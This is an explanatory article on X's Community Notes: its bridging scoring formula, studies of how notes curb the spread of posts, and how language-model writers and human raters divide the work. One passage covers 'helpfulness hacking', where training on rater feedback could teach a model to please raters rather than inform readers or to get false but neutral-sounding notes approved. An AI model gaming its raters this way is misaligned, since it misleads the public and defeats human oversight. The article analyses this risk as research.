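# Fact-checking by models and people together: models draft the context, people judge whether it helps

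## How crowd-written notes work and how ratings decide which are shown

Community Notes is a crowd-sourced fact-checking programme on the social media platform X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes, normally with a link to a source, that correct a misleading post or add missing context, and other volunteers rate whether each note helps. X shows a note to all users only when people who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar schemes. Since September 2025 X has also accepted notes from automated accounts that run on large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, though people still do all the rating. By June 2026 those accounts wrote more than half of the notes on display.

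Volunteers called *writers* propose notes and *raters* judge them; many volunteers do both. According to X's help page, contributors may write notes on any post, though newcomers start by rating and have to earn the right to write. A rater marks a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful and can tick reasons, for example that the note cites good sources or that its language is biased. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the public data of June 27, 2025 held about 133 million ratings by 1.15 million raters on 1.87 million notes. Just under 60% of those ratings were Helpful, 37% Not Helpful and 3% Somewhat Helpful.

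Each note starts with the status Needs More Ratings, and most keep it. The other two statuses are Helpful and Not Helpful, which a note gets when enough raters who normally disagree with each other agree on that rating. Only Helpful notes are shown to the general public. They appear directly beneath the post wherever it is shown, with no click needed to read them, and the post stays up.

A note's status can change as ratings come in. The Columbia Journalism Review described a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. Someone proposed a note refuting it the same day, and the note became Helpful about three hours later. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked its followers to vote the note down, and after roughly a day it fell back to Needs More Ratings. The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't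 prove it. Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and a second one.

### From Birdwatch to model-written notes

Twitter opened the programme to a first group of users in the United States on January 25, 2021, under the name Birdwatch. To join, a person needed a verified phone number, two-factor authentication and a year without rule violations. In the first 45 weeks, 2,558 writers produced 15,368 notes, according to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter's researchers set out the scoring method. The pilot ended in early October 2022, when Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the US. Poynter (2022) reported a month later that Elon Musk, the company's new owner, planned to rename the feature Community Notes.

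Meta followed X, ending its third-party fact-checking in the United States and putting notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation policies, states that Meta first built its system on X's open-source algorithm. It also describes a score that combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus", so Meta's rules are related to X's but not identical. Meta's *Community Notes*, the company's public explanation of the feature, adds that when its systems find a near-copy of a post that has a note, contributors say whether the note belongs there too. YouTube has also tested notes on videos, and TikTok has a version called Footnotes.

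In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper with three authors from X, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. X admitted its first AI writer, an automated account that submits model-written notes, on September 2, 2025, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Miller and colleagues run the programme at X, and their own AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 52% of all Helpful notes in June 2026. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, which a model drafts and then revises as raters respond. Miller and colleagues still describe the feature as a pilot.

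### The scoring formula

In a plain vote, the side with more raters would decide which notes are shown. Birdwatch began with a rule close to a plain vote, under which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful. Outside researchers soon pointed out that a coordinated group could exploit this rule. Twitter replaced it with a *bridging algorithm*, a scoring rule that favours notes that people with differing viewpoints find helpful. When Twitter announced the wider release in 2022, it contrasted this approach with feeds that rank by engagement, where divisive material tends to spread furthest.

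The core of the algorithm is an equation that predicts how a given rater *u* will rate a given note *n*:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The prediction r̂_un runs from 0 for Not Helpful through 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful to 1 for Helpful. The terms on the right divide the reasons for a rating among them:

- μ is the baseline, the general tendency of all raters to choose Helpful. On the full data of June 2025 the algorithm put it at 0.17.
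- i_u is the leniency of this rater, who may be generous or strict with every note.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n the note's slant, each a single number. Their product is positive when the two lie on the same side and negative when they lie on opposite sides.
- i_n is what remains: approval of the note that neither leniency nor viewpoint accounts for. This is the *helpfulness score*, and it decides the note's status.

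*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) offers everyday names for the first two terms, General Mood and Contributor Friendliness.

Nobody tells the program a rater's politics. It starts from guesses and adjusts all the numbers step by step until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings, and raters who keep agreeing end up with similar values of f_u. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that f_u closely tracks ideology in practice, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it. One number describes a person's views only crudely, but Wojcik and colleagues kept to one because adding a second reduced the prediction error on ratings held back for testing only from 0.076 to 0.073.

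The program minimises the sum of its fitting error and a penalty on large values, which discourages overfitting when data are sparse. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 times the square of each intercept (μ, i_u and i_n) and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor, so an intercept is penalised five times as heavily as a factor of the same size. The program therefore uses the viewpoint factors to fit ratings wherever it can, and raises i_n only for approval that viewpoint leaves unexplained.

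Suppose, for example, that μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and left-leaning raters have f_u = −1 and right-leaning raters f_u = +1. Two left-leaning raters mark a note Helpful, and two right-leaning raters mark it Not Helpful. A note factor of −0.5 reproduces all four ratings exactly, because the prediction is 0.5 + 0 + (−1)(−0.5) = 1 (Helpful) for the left and 0.5 + 0 + (+1)(−0.5) = 0 (Not Helpful) for the right. The note factor already explains the ratings, so the helpfulness score stays at zero.

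If all four raters choose Helpful, the note factor can't produce that pattern, because any nonzero value that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other. The factor is therefore zero, and the note's score, i_n, must be 0.5 to bring the prediction to 1 (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1).

Adding supporters from one side does little, as two further cases with the same assumptions show.

| Who rated the note, and how | Share Helpful | Note factor f_n | Helpfulness score i_n |
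|---|---|---|---|
| 2 left Helpful, 2 right Not Helpful | 50% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 left Helpful, 2 right Helpful | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 left Helpful, 1 right Not Helpful | 86% | −0.5 | about 0 |
| 7 left Helpful, nobody from the right | 100% | about −0.42 | about 0.08 |

The note with six supporters and one opponent would have passed the old 84% rule. When a note has seven supporters and no opponents, the ratings alone cannot separate broad appeal from partisan appeal, because nobody from the right has rated it. The model penalizes intercepts, which set a note's score, more heavily than factors, which represent viewpoint, so it attributes five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint and one-sixth to the score. A note therefore needs a mixed set of raters to score well. Even an accurate note stays near zero if the two sides split over it.

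### Why a note with few ratings scores low

The number of ratings matters as well as their mix. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty on i_n stays the same size however many ratings a note has, while the pull of the ratings grows with each one. Leave viewpoint aside, and call the part of a rating that the baseline and the rater's leniency do not explain its *residual*. The score that best balances fit against penalty is then

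i_n = (number of ratings × mean residual) ÷ (number of ratings + penalty)

Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 5 and the mean residual is 0.5. Five ratings give a score of 2.5 ÷ 10 = 0.25, twenty give 10 ÷ 25 = 0.40, and fifty give 25 ÷ 55, or about 0.45, even though the raters are equally approving in all three cases. The penalty's real strength depends on how the scoring code weighs it against the ratings, but a note that few people have rated always gets a lower score than it would without the penalty.

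That gap determines whether a note is shown, because the cut-offs are fixed. In the original design, a note is rated Helpful at a score of 0.40 or more and Not Helpful at −0.08 or less, and anything in between is Needs More Ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* uses the same two values when it runs the open-source code with the core scorer alone. In the illustration, five unanimous ratings therefore leave a note hidden, while twenty are just enough to make it Helpful. On the live platform, Miller and colleagues put the practical minimum at ten ratings for Helpful and five for Not Helpful. In their data, 54% of the notes at Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten ratings.

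In the version that Wojcik and colleagues published, the formula runs twice. The first pass gives every note a provisional status. The program then drops raters whose ratings matched the provisional status less than 66% of the time, counting only ratings made before a note had a label to copy. It also drops raters whose own notes have done badly. A second pass on the remaining ratings sets the final status. In the pilot, these filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. They keep out careless and hostile raters, but they must also remove some honest people who often disagree with the outcome.

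X has since added further checks. Under its ranking guide, as revised in March 2025, X holds every note for at least 30 minutes after it qualifies, so that more ratings can arrive. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its Helpful status, the hold can last up to 180 minutes. The model can only delay a note, since the formula still determines its status.

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the bridging rule chooses better notes than a vote. They showed some Twitter users outside the programme a misleading post alone and others the post with a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes selected by the bridging rule were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule, the same as for all the tested notes together. Republicans rated the notes selected by the bridging rule about ten percentage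 points more helpful than those selected by the 84% rule, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

The 41% probably overstates the benefit, since Twitter used that survey to choose among candidate algorithms, and the one that scores best in such a comparison tends to look better than it is. A new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 found a reduction of 26%, though it also included notes that scored too low to be shown publicly. Even 26% is a substantial effect for a sentence or two of text. However, Twitter's own staff produced that figure, and the programme was small at the time.

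### How few notes appear, and what they do to a post

Most proposed notes are never shown publicly. In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,074 posts from March to June 2023 that had a proposed note. X displayed a note on 6,753 of them (16.9%). Miller and colleagues report a lower figure for June 2026, when 10.4% of human-written notes reached Helpful status and 9.0% reached Not Helpful.

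The results differ partly because Slaughter and colleagues counted posts, while Miller and colleagues counted notes. A post with several proposed notes needs only one to succeed. Miller and colleagues also left out notes that had neither ten ratings nor a settled status, and including these would further lower the share that reaches Helpful. Some hidden notes are no loss because they are wrong or answer posts that needed no correction. But a note that stalls at six ratings stays hidden because too few people rated it, regardless of its quality.

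Once a note does appear, the post spreads less. Slaughter and colleagues recorded each post's reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. For each noted post they then built a *synthetic control*, a weighted blend of posts whose proposed notes never went up and whose earlier growth matched. The blend stands in for what would have happened without the note. As a check, they pretended that each note had arrived an hour early and found no effect in that hour, as one would hope. The journal PNAS published the study in September 2025 as *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*; the preprint gives these averages:

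| Measure | Reduction after the note appears | Reduction over the post's whole life | Implied share that came before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% | 75% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% | 70% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% | 68% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% | 59% |

The last column follows from the other two. A note cannot undo earlier reposts, so its effect over a post's whole life equals its effect after attachment multiplied by the share of activity still to come. For reposts, 11.4 ÷ 45.7 is about a quarter, so three-quarters of the reposting was over before the note arrived. A note that nearly halves further sharing therefore prevents about one repost in nine overall. The study also found that absolute reductions were largest when notes arrived soon after the post.

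*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) reports a stronger effect. Across 237,180 noted posts with more than 431 million reposts, it finds that a note cuts subsequent spread by 61.2% on average. This figure should be compared with the 45.7%, which also describes reposts after the note appears, rather than with the 11.4%. The remaining gap may come from the sample or the method. Chuai and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which assumes that the posts being compared would have followed parallel paths without the note. Slaughter and colleagues consider this a strong assumption and chose their own method to avoid it. An earlier version of the Chuai study also found that a note roughly doubles the odds that the author deletes the post (an increase of 103%).

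Twitter's own randomised test found a still smaller effect, with people who saw notes 25–34% less likely to like or repost than people who did not. The test measured the choices of individuals who were shown a post. When one person declines to repost, that person's followers don't get the chance to repost it either, so the total can fall by more than each reader's willingness does. This is why the individual figure is compatible with the larger platform-wide ones.

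### Where the time goes

Published figures for the delay range from half an hour to ten hours, but they measure different intervals. Half an hour is the minimum hold in X's guide, which starts only once a note qualifies as Helpful. The three hours in the Jacqueline Kennedy case run from when the proposed note appeared to when it reached Helpful status, which includes the time spent collecting ratings and any hold. Ten hours is the age of a post when it reaches one of the feeds from which AI writers choose posts. X fills these feeds as users ask for notes. Miller and colleagues found that the median post was 604 minutes old in the smallest feed and 185 minutes old in the largest, which requires the least evidence of demand. A post enters the largest feed first and moves into smaller ones as evidence of demand accumulates, so an AI writer with access to the larger feeds may have written a note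 on it well before it reaches the smallest. Human writers can write a note as soon as they see a post.

The delay before a reader sees a note on a misleading post consists of the time until somebody notices the post and writes the note, the time until enough raters of differing views respond, and the hold. The shares in the table above measure this whole delay in lost effect instead of hours. That is more useful here because a three-hour delay may be harmless for a post that spreads over a week but far too long for one that peaks within a few hours.

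Volunteers have to find a claim worth checking, research it and write the note. Miller and colleagues say this effort limits the supply of notes and delays them. Language models can research and draft notes much faster, which is the argument for letting them write. But faster drafting shortens only the wait before a note is written. People still have to rate each note, and additional notes have to share the same raters.

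## Which tasks go to models and which stay with people

To check a post, somebody has to notice it, decide whether it needs context, research the claim and draft a note. Raters then judge the draft, and a rule turns their judgements into a decision about what readers see. A model could take over any of these tasks, and the arrangements people have tried differ mainly in which ones they give to models.

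In an example from *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), a post on X announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if he won re-election. One volunteer wrote a note saying that a president has no authority to cancel debt, and linked to a report on a Supreme Court ruling about student loans. Another wrote that Biden was "not going to do it" and gave "Commonsense.com" as the source. A third pointed out that the administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. Volunteers had noticed the post, researched it and drafted three notes, but all three had the status "Needs More Ratings", so readers saw none of them.

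Judging a note and deciding whether to show it are separate steps. On X, raters judge the notes, but the company writes the formula and rules that determine which ones appear. One rule lets volunteers write a note saying that a post is accurate, but X never displays such a note, however much raters approve of it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, counted 2,981 of these notes on posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026.

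### The 2025 proposal and what it assumes

Li and colleagues proposed a scheme in which models can write notes but only people rate them. Models could also look for posts that need a note, giving priority to those that seem likely to spread or mislead, or that users have flagged. All notes would enter the same pool, and raters would judge them on the same scale whether a person or a model wrote them.

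People would keep writing notes because they have strengths that models lack. Li and colleagues mention breaking news, where there is little published material to search, and niche subjects that a few volunteers know well. People also understand how other people will read a post. Some volunteers have found unplanned uses for notes, such as flagging scams or crediting the original creator of a copied post.

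The case for this division is that trust in notes comes from the people who evaluate them, whoever drafts them. If so, a platform can speed up drafting without losing that trust. Li and colleagues' argument depends on five premises, though they don't list them as such.

Models have to draft notes that are worth approving. The only evidence Li and colleagues could cite for this was 2024 research in which an automated system matched human notes in some circumstances. Models now write a large share of the notes displayed, which is stronger evidence that they can draft well enough. Had the drafts been poor, raters would have wasted time on them, but few would have reached the public.

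Ratings also have to reflect the quality of notes, especially their accuracy. If raters reward notes for sounding neutral and well sourced, a model that writes that way can get false notes approved. Li and colleagues list this as a risk of their proposal and expect it to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. A human writer can exploit the same weakness, but on far fewer posts.

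More drafts could lead to fewer displayed notes if the number of ratings doesn't also grow. Real ratings aren't spread evenly, but suppose raters supply 2,000 a day and every note gets the same number. With 200 notes, each gets ten, the practical minimum for Helpful status. If models double the number of notes to 400, each gets five, and X can't show any of them.

The raters must judge independently of the model. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters all ask the same chatbot whether a note is correct, and the chatbot repeats the drafting model's mistake, both groups may rate the note Helpful. The bridging algorithm can't distinguish this from independent agreement between people who usually disagree, so it gives the false note a high helpfulness score.

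Feedback has to improve the drafts without teaching the model to game the raters. Li and colleagues want to use ratings for reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), which trains a model to write notes that a varied set of raters will probably find helpful. If the model learns what pleases raters instead of what informs readers, every round of training makes the notes worse. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking". They also worry about a milder outcome, in which the notes all converge on the same bland style because it offends nobody.

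Some of these failures would be easier to notice than others. If drafts were poor or ratings scarce, fewer notes would reach Helpful, and X's own figures would show the drop. But if raters rewarded style, copied the model's judgement or trained it to flatter them, the share of Helpful notes could hold steady or even rise while accuracy fell. To detect that, somebody would have to check the notes by means other than ratings.

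### Other ways to divide the work

Several other arrangements keep more of the work with people, or less.

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who judges the text before readers see it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' proposal | People and models | Volunteer raters |
| Grok's replies on X | A model | Nobody |
| Supernotes | A model, from people's notes | A simulated jury picks the draft; raters would then judge it |
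| Model as critic | People, who revise after a model's feedback | Volunteer raters |
| Professional review | A model | Fact-checkers |

Leaving people out altogether gives the fastest answer. When a user replies to a post with "@grok is this true?", Grok usually answers within seconds. Wack and Warren matched a sample of these questions with the Community Notes data. X displayed a note on 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in the sample, which held about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. Grok can also call a post accurate, which a displayed note cannot do. Where it gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% of the posts true.

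However, *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), which studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, found that these answers rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked. Nobody has to approve them, and only 30.4% of those in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. By comparison, 77% of the notes on US politics collected for *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) cite an outside source, although most of those notes were never displayed. A wrong reply to one person does less damage than a wrong note under a popular post, so lighter checking may be reasonable. But it also leaves X without ratings that could show where Grok goes wrong.

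People still contribute to the drafting of Supernotes, because a language model writes them from volunteers' existing notes. De and colleagues designed them for posts like the one about medical debt, where volunteers had found useful facts but no single note had won broad approval. For each post, the model writes 100 candidate notes, each from a different selection or ordering of the existing notes. The system then discards candidates that are biased, speculative or too long, and any with a link that is broken or that no volunteer had supplied.

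A simulated jury then rates the remaining candidates. The system picks real raters at random and predicts how each would rate the text. Its predictor, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, uses the wording of the post and the note, along with the rater's leniency and viewpoint (i_u and f_u in the scoring formula). The system draws each rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. If it always took the most likely rating, a jury whose members each had a 60% chance of choosing Helpful would be unanimous. The Community Notes formula then scores the simulated ratings, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the Supernote. For the medical debt post, the Supernote combined the Supreme Court ruling with the plan for credit reports and dropped the remark from "Commonsense.com".

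De and colleagues showed 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, pairs of notes on posts from a pool of 100. Without knowing which note was which, the participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. Summarising the volunteers' notes was not the whole benefit. The jury also contributed, because people in a smaller follow-up preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate for the same post 61.5% of the time.

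The 75.2% applies only to favourable cases. De and colleagues included a post only if their own predictor had scored the Supernote above the best existing note and above 0.40, the threshold for Helpful. When real people rated them, Supernotes averaged 0.32, higher than the existing notes' 0.24 but still below the threshold. Each Supernote had only about five ratings, which lowers a score by itself, so the shortfall doesn't prove that the jury's scores were too high.

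Merging also requires existing notes. Only 54% of the 488 test posts that Singh and colleagues used had an unfinished note to work from. De and colleagues waited until an hour after each post's third note to generate a Supernote. Their method can improve volunteers' notes, but readers still have to wait for volunteers to write them.

A model can instead criticise human drafts. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) asked 893 people to write a note and let them revise it after feedback from GPT-4. Each writer received counterarguments, support for their note, or a neutral restatement of it. Another 1,354 people, Democrats and Republicans, then rated the original and revised notes. Writers used counterarguments least, but notes by those who did use them were the most likely to improve.

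That second finding is less clear-cut than it seems. Among Republican raters, the estimated link between using the feedback and improving the note was much stronger for counterarguments than for support (3.82 against 2.24, in log-odds), but among Democrats the two were almost equal (3.71 and 3.66). Mohammadi and Yasseri also measured uptake by comparing the wording of the feedback with that of the revised note. Feedback that restates a note will resemble the revision even if the writer changes nothing, while a counterargument starts out less similar, so some of the apparent reluctance to use counterarguments may come from the measure. They did not check factual accuracy. This arrangement leaves people in charge of every sentence but saves them little time, since they still do the research and also have to respond to the feedback.

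Professional fact-checkers could judge what models find. The closest evidence comes from a test by Thomas Renault and colleagues, described by Wack and Warren, in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. (Bobek and colleagues give Grok's figure as about 54%, perhaps from another version of the study.) Because the fact-checkers disagreed so often, the match rate can't establish whether Grok was as good as they were or whether many of the posts had no clear answer. Their disagreement does suggest that one professional per draft would be too few. Hiring several would bring back the limits on speed and scale that led platforms to try volunteers, and Li and colleagues add that large parts of the public don't trust professional fact-checkers.

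### Letting models judge as well

If raters' time is scarce, a platform might let models do some of the rating. The simulated jury in Supernotes already predicts ratings, although De and colleagues used it only to choose between drafts. While evaluating GitSearch, a system that works out what information a post lacks and then searches for it, Singh and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to score notes directly for helpfulness and compared its scores with those of human evaluators. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, HealthJudge, on the statuses that X's raters had given to health notes.

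| Model judge | What it had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Supernotes jury | The note that raters scored highest on each post | Correct 70% of the time; guessing gives about 36% |
| GPT-5.2, untrained for the task | Helpfulness scores from two human evaluators on 300 notes | Spearman correlation 0.449 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained for the task | Helpful or Not Helpful status of 1,000 health notes | Macro-F1 of 74% |
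| HealthJudge, trained on other health notes | The same 1,000 notes | Macro-F1 of 81% |

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, so 0.449 is moderate agreement. Singh and colleagues also report a Kendall correlation of 0.376. If there were no ties, this would mean the model and the humans put about 69 out of 100 pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50 by chance.

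That much disagreement can change the result of a comparison. The human evaluators preferred GitSearch's notes to those of a simplified Supernotes system 81% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored the two almost equally, at 3.22 and 3.13 out of 5, on the posts where both systems could produce a note. One likely reason is that GPT-5.2 compared each draft with a human-written note that raters had approved, which puts a good note at a disadvantage if it makes its case differently. The human evaluators were two people with research experience, not a politically mixed crowd, so the 0.449 is weak evidence of how well the model would stand in for X's raters.

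HealthJudge comes closer to that test. Macro-F1 weights the two labels equally, which matters because 80% of the test notes were Helpful. A judge that called everything Helpful would be right 80% of the time but would get a macro-F1 of only 44%. HealthJudge's 81% is good by comparison. But Wu and colleagues could test it only on notes that had reached a verdict, and 87.9% of health notes never do. A platform would most want a substitute rater for those notes, but they have no crowd verdict to check it against.

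### Accuracy and legitimacy

High agreement with raters is a good goal only if the raters are right. One argument for human judges is that they catch errors models miss. Wu and colleagues dispute this, and name Li and colleagues' proposal in doing so. They had GPT-4.1 compare 634 health notes that raters had judged Helpful with the notes' sources. About 11% cited nothing relevant to the post, and another 14% misrepresented what they cited. After a last check by HealthJudge, 73% of the notes remained. One of the notes that failed answered a false claim about COVID-19 vaccines and heart disease with a link to a general page on heart risk that never mentioned vaccines.

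Three annotators reviewed samples of GPT-4.1's decisions and accepted 199 out of 200. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they judged whether the model's reasoning was acceptable instead of reaching their own verdict first. GPT-4.1 also saw only the passage from each source that best matched the post, so it may have wrongly failed some notes whose support was elsewhere on the page. But even if only half of those failures are real, raters approved many badly sourced notes. This is a reason to have models check sources, and the case will get stronger if models improve.

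Human judgement could still be useful after models become better than the average rater. A model judge may make the same mistakes as the drafting model, particularly if both come from the same developer or rely on the same search results. People also make many mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones, provided they haven't asked the model for the answer.

Li and colleagues' main argument is about legitimacy and doesn't depend on who makes fewer errors. They see notes as an alternative to a central authority that tells the public what is true. If X's own model chose the notes, X would become that authority again by choosing the model and its instructions. Even perfect predictions of people's ratings wouldn't solve this, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election.

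This argument also has weak points. X already sets the formula, the thresholds and the conditions for becoming a rater, so human rating limits the company's power without removing it. The claim that readers trust notes because people rate them is partly empirical, but Li and colleagues assert it without testing it. Bobek and colleagues cite research in which people trusted crowd-written notes more than professional fact-checks. That research compares volunteers with experts, so it doesn't show how readers would react to notes approved by a model.

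Both arguments are compatible with a mixed system in which models check sources and people have the final say. Wu and colleagues recommend something similar, with models doing a first evaluation under human oversight. X already does a version of this for Collaborative Notes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) report in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that a model estimates the accuracy of each draft and X rejects those that score too low, making up to ten attempts before it gives up on the post. Such a filter can't display a false note without the raters' approval, but it can hold back accurate notes, and raters can't catch those mistakes because they never see the rejected drafts.

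## How a model chooses a post and drafts a note

An AI writer's software doesn't browse X but uses its API to retrieve posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the claim is true. One such post might show a bin full of torn envelopes and claim that a county has thrown away votes. The AI writer then has to work out what the post claims, search for evidence, judge whether readers need a correction and, if so, fit it into 280 characters.

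### Li and Bakker's pipeline

Li and Bakker published the code and prompts of the AI writer they ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The software first gathers the post's text, its time of posting, any post it quotes or replies to, and its images or a still from its video. It passes these to Grok-4-fast, a model that can search the web and X. The prompt tells Grok to check first who posted this, whether the profile suggests parody, and whether commenters take it as a joke. Grok then looks for pages from outlets on the left, centre and right that confirm or refute the claim, and returns each link with a line on how the page relates to the post. For the torn envelopes, a good result might be a county statement that staff had emptied the envelopes and counted the ballots.

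Another model, GPT-5-mini, reads this evidence and chooses among three outcomes: write a note, no note needed, or not enough evidence. It is prompted to lean towards no note when unsure. It dropped 29.0% of all retrieved posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and 6.9% because the evidence was too thin, which left about 64%.

Li and Bakker later checked how often volunteers had written notes on the dropped posts. Of the posts dropped as not needing a note, 38.6% received one from a human writer, and 7.8% received one that was rated Helpful. For posts dropped for lack of evidence, the figures were 45.1% and 12.2%. Overall, people wrote a Helpful note on about 9% of the dropped posts, or about three of every hundred posts the pipeline had retrieved. This loss is modest, but the count excludes any dropped post that deserved a note and never got a good one.

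For the remaining posts, GPT-5-mini writes the note. It may use only the evidence Grok returned, must cite at least one of the links, and should address the post's main claim instead of trivial errors. It isn't given the notes others have proposed, so it can't borrow from them. Automatic checks then cover the note's length, whether its links work, and its score from ClaimOpinion, a classifier that X provides to all AI writers.

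The link check is needed because language models sometimes invent plausible web addresses. Nathan Young built the bot behind what he calls the first model-written note that X displayed. His *World's First AI Community Note* describes how a model reads each cited page to confirm that its text supports the note. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a stricter rule for a political bot linked to MediaWise, the Poynter Institute's media-literacy project. The software takes links only from real search results and discards any draft in which the model has typed an address itself. This rules out invented links, but a real page can still fail to support the note, so Young's check is still needed.

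### What ClaimOpinion scores

ClaimOpinion estimates whether raters will find a note Helpful. X built it by training DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on past notes to predict their status and the reasons raters ticked. A note scores well if it addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion.

X also uses the score to admit new AI writers, according to Miller and colleagues. Of a newcomer's latest 50 notes, at least 15 must score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score below the 5th percentile. The bar is low, since only five of the 65 accounts that began the process failed on it.

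The classifier can't look anything up, so a calmly worded note saying the envelopes came from a different county could score well even if that were false. ClaimOpinion can filter out notes that argue or don't address the post's main point, but another part of the pipeline has to check the facts.

### Inside the Community Writer

X's own Community Writer does the same job on a much larger scale. Miller and colleagues released its code and froze its design from June 2 to June 29, 2026, to measure it. It works through the public interface like any other AI writer, but unlike Li and Bakker's pipeline, it first predicts which posts are worth the effort.

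The prediction comes from the Notable Post Model, a small neural network that estimates whether a post will end up with a Helpful note from anybody. Its inputs include:

- the post's likes, replies, reposts, bookmarks and views, also measured relative to its age and audience;
- the author's follower count, posting history and past notes;
- the post's age, language, text and any media.

The Notable Post Model learned from posts that had appeared in X's feeds, each labelled by whether it had a Helpful note. An accurate post therefore gets the same label as a false one whose notes never got enough agreement from raters. As a result, the model estimates whether a note on a post would be rated Helpful rather than whether the post is false. Choosing posts this way saves raters' time, but it could also steer drafting away from false claims that divide people.

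In the largest feed, the model passed 17.1% of posts. Before filtering, that feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human writer had earned a Helpful note; after filtering, it contained 55.8%. The filter removed about five-sixths of the feed's posts, including about a quarter of those that volunteers had shown to be worth a note. The Community Writer switches the filter off for the smallest feed, where users have already shown strong demand.

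Posts that pass go into work queues, and the Community Writer gives priority to the smallest feeds and the highest predictions. Within each queue, it takes the newest post first. If a hundred posts are already waiting in its queue when the envelope post arrives, the envelope post goes ahead of them. Older posts wait longer, but they may have already done most of their spreading.

Two models then research the post in parallel. Grok 4.20 works from a detailed prompt about when a correction is worthwhile and what makes a note convincing. CN Grok, a version with extra training on Community Notes data, has a shorter prompt that includes the sources users most often suggested when they requested a note. Both can search the web and X, open links, and retrieve images and video. Each can write up to three candidate notes, or none. ClaimOpinion then picks the best candidate from each model.

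The note then goes to the *rejectors*, models that check for reasons to hold it back. The Helpfulness Rejector, a specially trained version of Grok, can do its own research and predicts whether the note will reach Helpful status on this particular post. Its threshold is more lenient where more users want a note. The Recent Context Rejector compares the note with 200 earlier ones from the Community Writer, half that reached Helpful status and half that raters turned down. It blocks the note only if the note repeats an identifiable mistake. The Community Writer samples each of these two rejectors five times per note.

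For posts with pictures or video, the Screenshot Rejector compares screenshots of the post with full-page screenshots of the cited sources. If a note says that the envelope photograph dates from 2018, the source has to show that exact photograph. When a note fails, the Community Writer repeats the check three times, and the note must pass all three.

Suppose a sound note passes any single check 90% of the time, a bad note passes 20% of the time, and the checks are independent. The sound note gets through with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 97%, and the bad one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³, or about 21%. The three repeat checks let through most sound notes that failed the first by chance, and hardly any more bad ones. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because a model that misreads a screenshot once is likely to misread it again.

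If notes from both models survive, the Community Writer submits the one from CN Grok. On a random 10% of posts, it can submit the other as well. Most drafts never get that far, as the June 2026 counts for the largest feed show:

| Stage | Posts left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Post appears in the feed | 682,889 | |
| Notable Post Model passes it | 116,649 | 17% |
| At least one model drafts a note | 76,787 | 66% |
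| The Community Writer submits a note | 8,981 | 12% |
| A note reaches Helpful | 946 | 11% |

The system discards nearly nine in ten of the posts it has drafts for, so writing text is not the hard part. In the smallest feed, it submitted notes on 28% of the posts with drafts, and almost the same share of those notes reached Helpful as in the largest feed. Stricter filtering therefore seems to make up for the largest feed's weaker selection of posts.

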